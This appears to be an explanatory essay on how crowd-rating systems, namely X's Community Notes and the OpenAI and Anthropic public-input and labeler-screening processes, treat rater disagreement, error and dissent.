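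Some careless raters can pass. In Purnell's data, 68.5% of the human-written notes that got a verdict ended up as Helpful, as did 88.8% of the AI-written ones. Someone who clicked "Helpful" on a typical selection of the human-written notes without reading them would score about 0.69, just enough to pass. Like the agreement filters in research datasets, the rule has trouble catching people who always give the most common answer.

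The formula gives dissenters some protection. Notes that split people along the model's line usually stay in "Needs More Ratings", and ratings of those notes don't count towards the score, so a conservative who rejects notes that only liberals like usually isn't penalized. The formula can still penalize people who disagree with both sides, such as a specialist who rejects a popular note because it is wrong.

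X also runs separate models for particular topics, and it doesn't apply the filter to them. According to the March 2025 documentation, these models work better without the filter, which "tends to remove too many ratings". Andreou and Sirivianos still listed rater filtering as part of the system in 2026.

X's engineers chose the formula and the cut-offs, but nobody at X decides whether an individual rating is an error. The documentation on the scores describes no appeal, so a rater who has been dropped has to match more outcomes to be counted again. But someone who disagrees with a note on their own post can request additional review, according to X's help page, though staff can't edit the note. Outsiders can check the calculation because the code and ratings are public. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the algorithm independently and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes.

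### Reasons to agree with the expected outcome

A second score, "rating impact", gives contributors a reason to guess how others will rate a note. It rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's final status and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a rating impact of 5 before they can write notes.

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied what happened after X introduced this score in September 2022. The share of raters on the smaller side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well the note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Raters on the smaller side also rated proportionally fewer controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points compared with other raters.

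Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the timing makes it hard to confirm. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and Purnell dates the first notes on the main site to that autumn. Both changes could have affected how people rated. The correlation would also have fallen if people had started judging notes on their merits instead of by political side, which would be good news.

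The proposed alternative weights raters by how predictable they are instead of how often they match the outcome. It fits the usual model, calculates the gap between each person's actual and predicted ratings, and then gives more weight to people whose gaps are small. Someone who consistently rates from a minority viewpoint would keep their influence, because the model predicts their disagreement. In tests on X's data, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%.

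It would still not protect every dissenter, because "predictable" here means predictable from a rater's leniency and position on one line. The nurse might reject any note, on either side, that gives medical advice without a source. Her rule would be consistent, but the model can't represent it, so her ratings would look erratic and lose weight. Ratings from someone who always misreads the task in a way that fits the line would not lose weight.

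### A second line of disagreement

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two dimensions instead of one. The second dimension improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen, while a third added little. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets, which was largely independent of left-right politics.

This matters for notes that people across the political spectrum accept but that divide people who trust official sources from people who don't. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division over trust in official sources, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most.

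Andreou and Sirivianos avoid calling these missing notes mistakes. The notes had low helpfulness scores whether the model used one line or two, so some may have been worse. But the one-line model records them only as unpopular and loses the fact that a whole group of raters found them helpful. According to its documentation, X uses a single line to avoid overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones, and expected to add dimensions as the data grew. Until it does, the choice of a single line limits which disagreements the system can detect.

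### The Los Angeles ballot count

The opposite problem arose over a factual question. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on June 2, 2026, posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 ballots contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a screenshot of the Associated Press's automated results. The feed had added the votes for one group of candidates 60 seconds before those for Pratt's group. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

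DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one corrected it, many of them citing the county's results, and eight argued that it was true. None of the 60 notes achieved Helpful status, and the posts had about 25 million views in total. The notes had plenty of ratings, and an independent tracking tool classed nearly all of them as lacking consensus rather than as waiting for more raters.

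Under the Community Notes formula, raters who reject an accurate correction because they believe a false claim have the same effect as the 20 who rejected note A. If the rejections come mostly from one side, the model attributes them to viewpoint and the note stays hidden. Many of these raters may have been wrong about a fact that anyone could look up, but it is less clear whether they made an error in the sense of giving an answer they would take back. Some might have changed their rating after seeing the second update. Others distrusted the people who published it and might have stood by their rating. The system can't separate these two groups because it doesn't collect information on whether raters would stand by their ratings.

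DiResta attributes the deadlock to partisan raters. That is plausible, but the inference is based on the pattern of outcomes, not on what raters said. Some may have rejected a note because of its wording or source. Others may have thought the post didn't need a note, a view so common that contributors abbreviate it as "NNN" ("note not needed").

NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, looked for false claims on X about the November 2026 US midterm elections. According to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026), only 13 of the posts NewsGuard identified carried a note, and 93.1% of the false claims had none. That figure doesn't distinguish posts for which nobody wrote a note from posts whose notes failed to win support on both sides. According to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), requiring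 consensus makes notes more credible to people who distrust fact-checkers, but it often keeps even well-supported corrections from appearing on intensely partisan subjects.

X could let experts overrule raters on checkable facts, and the correction about the ballots would then have appeared within hours. But someone would have to decide which questions are checkable and which experts to trust, and Community Notes was meant to avoid giving anyone that kind of authority.

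### Simulated raters with known motives

Nobody knows which notes on X are truly helpful or which raters are honest, so Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They gave every note a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and every rater a true leniency and viewpoint, then compared the notes the algorithm published with the notes it should have published.

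The study measured two main kinds of failure. The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm doesn't publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that aren't helpful enough to qualify. When 2,000 unpolarized raters each rated all 2,000 notes, suppression was 1.3% and pollution was 7.0%. In the main simulations, which had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters with ratings spread as unevenly as they are on X, both rates were 30 to 40% even with honest raters and no polarization. Suppression rose above 80% when raters varied a lot in leniency, and pollution approached 80% when the notes were highly polarized.

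When there were no bad raters, most of these errors were small. The published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have been published. For example, a published note with a true score of 0.39 counts as an error, although readers would hardly notice the difference between it and a note that just qualified.

Truong and colleagues then added raters who deliberately marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, even without coordinating, no helpful notes were published. When the bad raters targeted only notes with one viewpoint, about 20% of all raters had to be bad to suppress every helpful note on that side, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When raters were polarized or mostly chose notes from one side, as few as 5% of raters acting this way could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

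X's filter removed most bad raters when they were fairly rare. Once their share exceeded about 12%, they influenced the outcomes so much that their ratings no longer looked inaccurate, and the filter stopped catching them. Any score that compares raters with a result they helped to produce has this weakness, including the estimated accuracy in Dawid-Skene.

These thresholds are not predictions for X. The simulated saboteurs knew exactly how helpful each note was, while real ones can only guess, so in that respect the test was too hard. It was also too easy, because everyone in it had a viewpoint on a single line, as the algorithm assumes. The simulation also included no raters who shared a sincere factual error, as many did in Los Angeles. Raters who reject accurate notes in good faith could do much the same damage as saboteurs.

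### How OpenAI screened its raters

AI companies have usually dealt with disagreement before rating begins, by choosing who gets to rate. When OpenAI's researchers screened labelers for InstructGPT in 2022, they looked for 75% agreement on each of two tests, marking which texts were sensitive and ranking a model's outputs. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive requests, and the researchers wanted these to average about 6 out of 7. Finally, applicants said which groups' sensitive topics they felt able to recognise.

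An answer therefore counted as an error if it differed from the researchers' own labels. Labelers could raise questions after OpenAI hired them, but by then it had used the test to select people who mostly agreed with the researchers.

OpenAI described its test for screening raters, but a year later, citing competition and safety, it gave no details in its GPT-4 technical report of how it had constructed its dataset. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a company's screening removes careless raters or dissenters.

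### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

In August 2025, OpenAI published a comparison of people's judgments with its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible replies to sensitive requests and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's own models ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

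Participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI treated their disagreements as possible reasons to change the document rather than as errors by the participants. It turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and put off or turned down others. For example, the Model Spec restricted political content tailored to particular audiences, and participants were more willing to let a chatbot write it. OpenAI kept the restriction because of the risk of large-scale targeted political persuasion. Participants were also more open to erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed to do more research and product work first.

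OpenAI did not base either refusal on a claim that the participants were mistaken. It understood what they wanted and gave its own reasons for not doing it, which is more honest than removing their answers as noise. The written explanations could also reveal a misreading that a ranking alone would hide. But OpenAI decided which disagreements became proposals and which proposals to accept, and participants had no vote on either.

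The comparison can also miss minority views. Suppose the Model Spec favours the short painkiller answer and 70 of 100 participants agree. If OpenAI compares the Spec with the average ranking, it will find no conflict, and the 30 who want a referral will not prompt a proposal.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, asked about 1,000 US adults to help write one. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

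Before using the statements, the organisers removed those that were hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant, badly formatted, duplicate or technically infeasible. Some of these categories cover errors, such as a half-typed sentence. "Irrelevant" and "infeasible" require more judgment, because a participant may sincerely want something that the organisers consider beside the point or impossible.

Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. To find statements that both groups supported, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other that agrees. Polis adjusts the shares slightly so that a handful of votes can't produce an extreme score.

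| Statement | Agree in the group of 800 | Agree in the group of 200 | Agree overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.38 |
| Second | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 |
| Third | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0.09 |

The second statement ranks above the first, even though fewer people agree with it. As in Community Notes, a small group can hold back something that most people want.

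Mistaken votes stay in the calculation. If 95% of both groups actually agree with a statement and 10% of votes are slips, the observed agreement is 86% in each group, and the score falls from 0.90 to 0.74. This drop matters only for statements near the cut-off. Slips affect the scores of popular statements similarly, so their ranking changes little.

The organisers merged similar high-scoring statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers, in the style of Anthropic's existing constitution. Merging and rewriting can change a statement's meaning. For example, "The AI should suggest a pharmacist" and "the AI should be careful with medical advice" might become one principle about caution, and someone could support that principle while opposing automatic referrals. Participants had voted on the original statements but not on the final wording.

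The third statement in the table could be the nurse's, that a chatbot should never give a dose without a referral. Thirty percent of participants agree with it, which is more people than the smaller group contains. But they are spread evenly across both groups, so they cannot block anything under this method, and their statement comes last.
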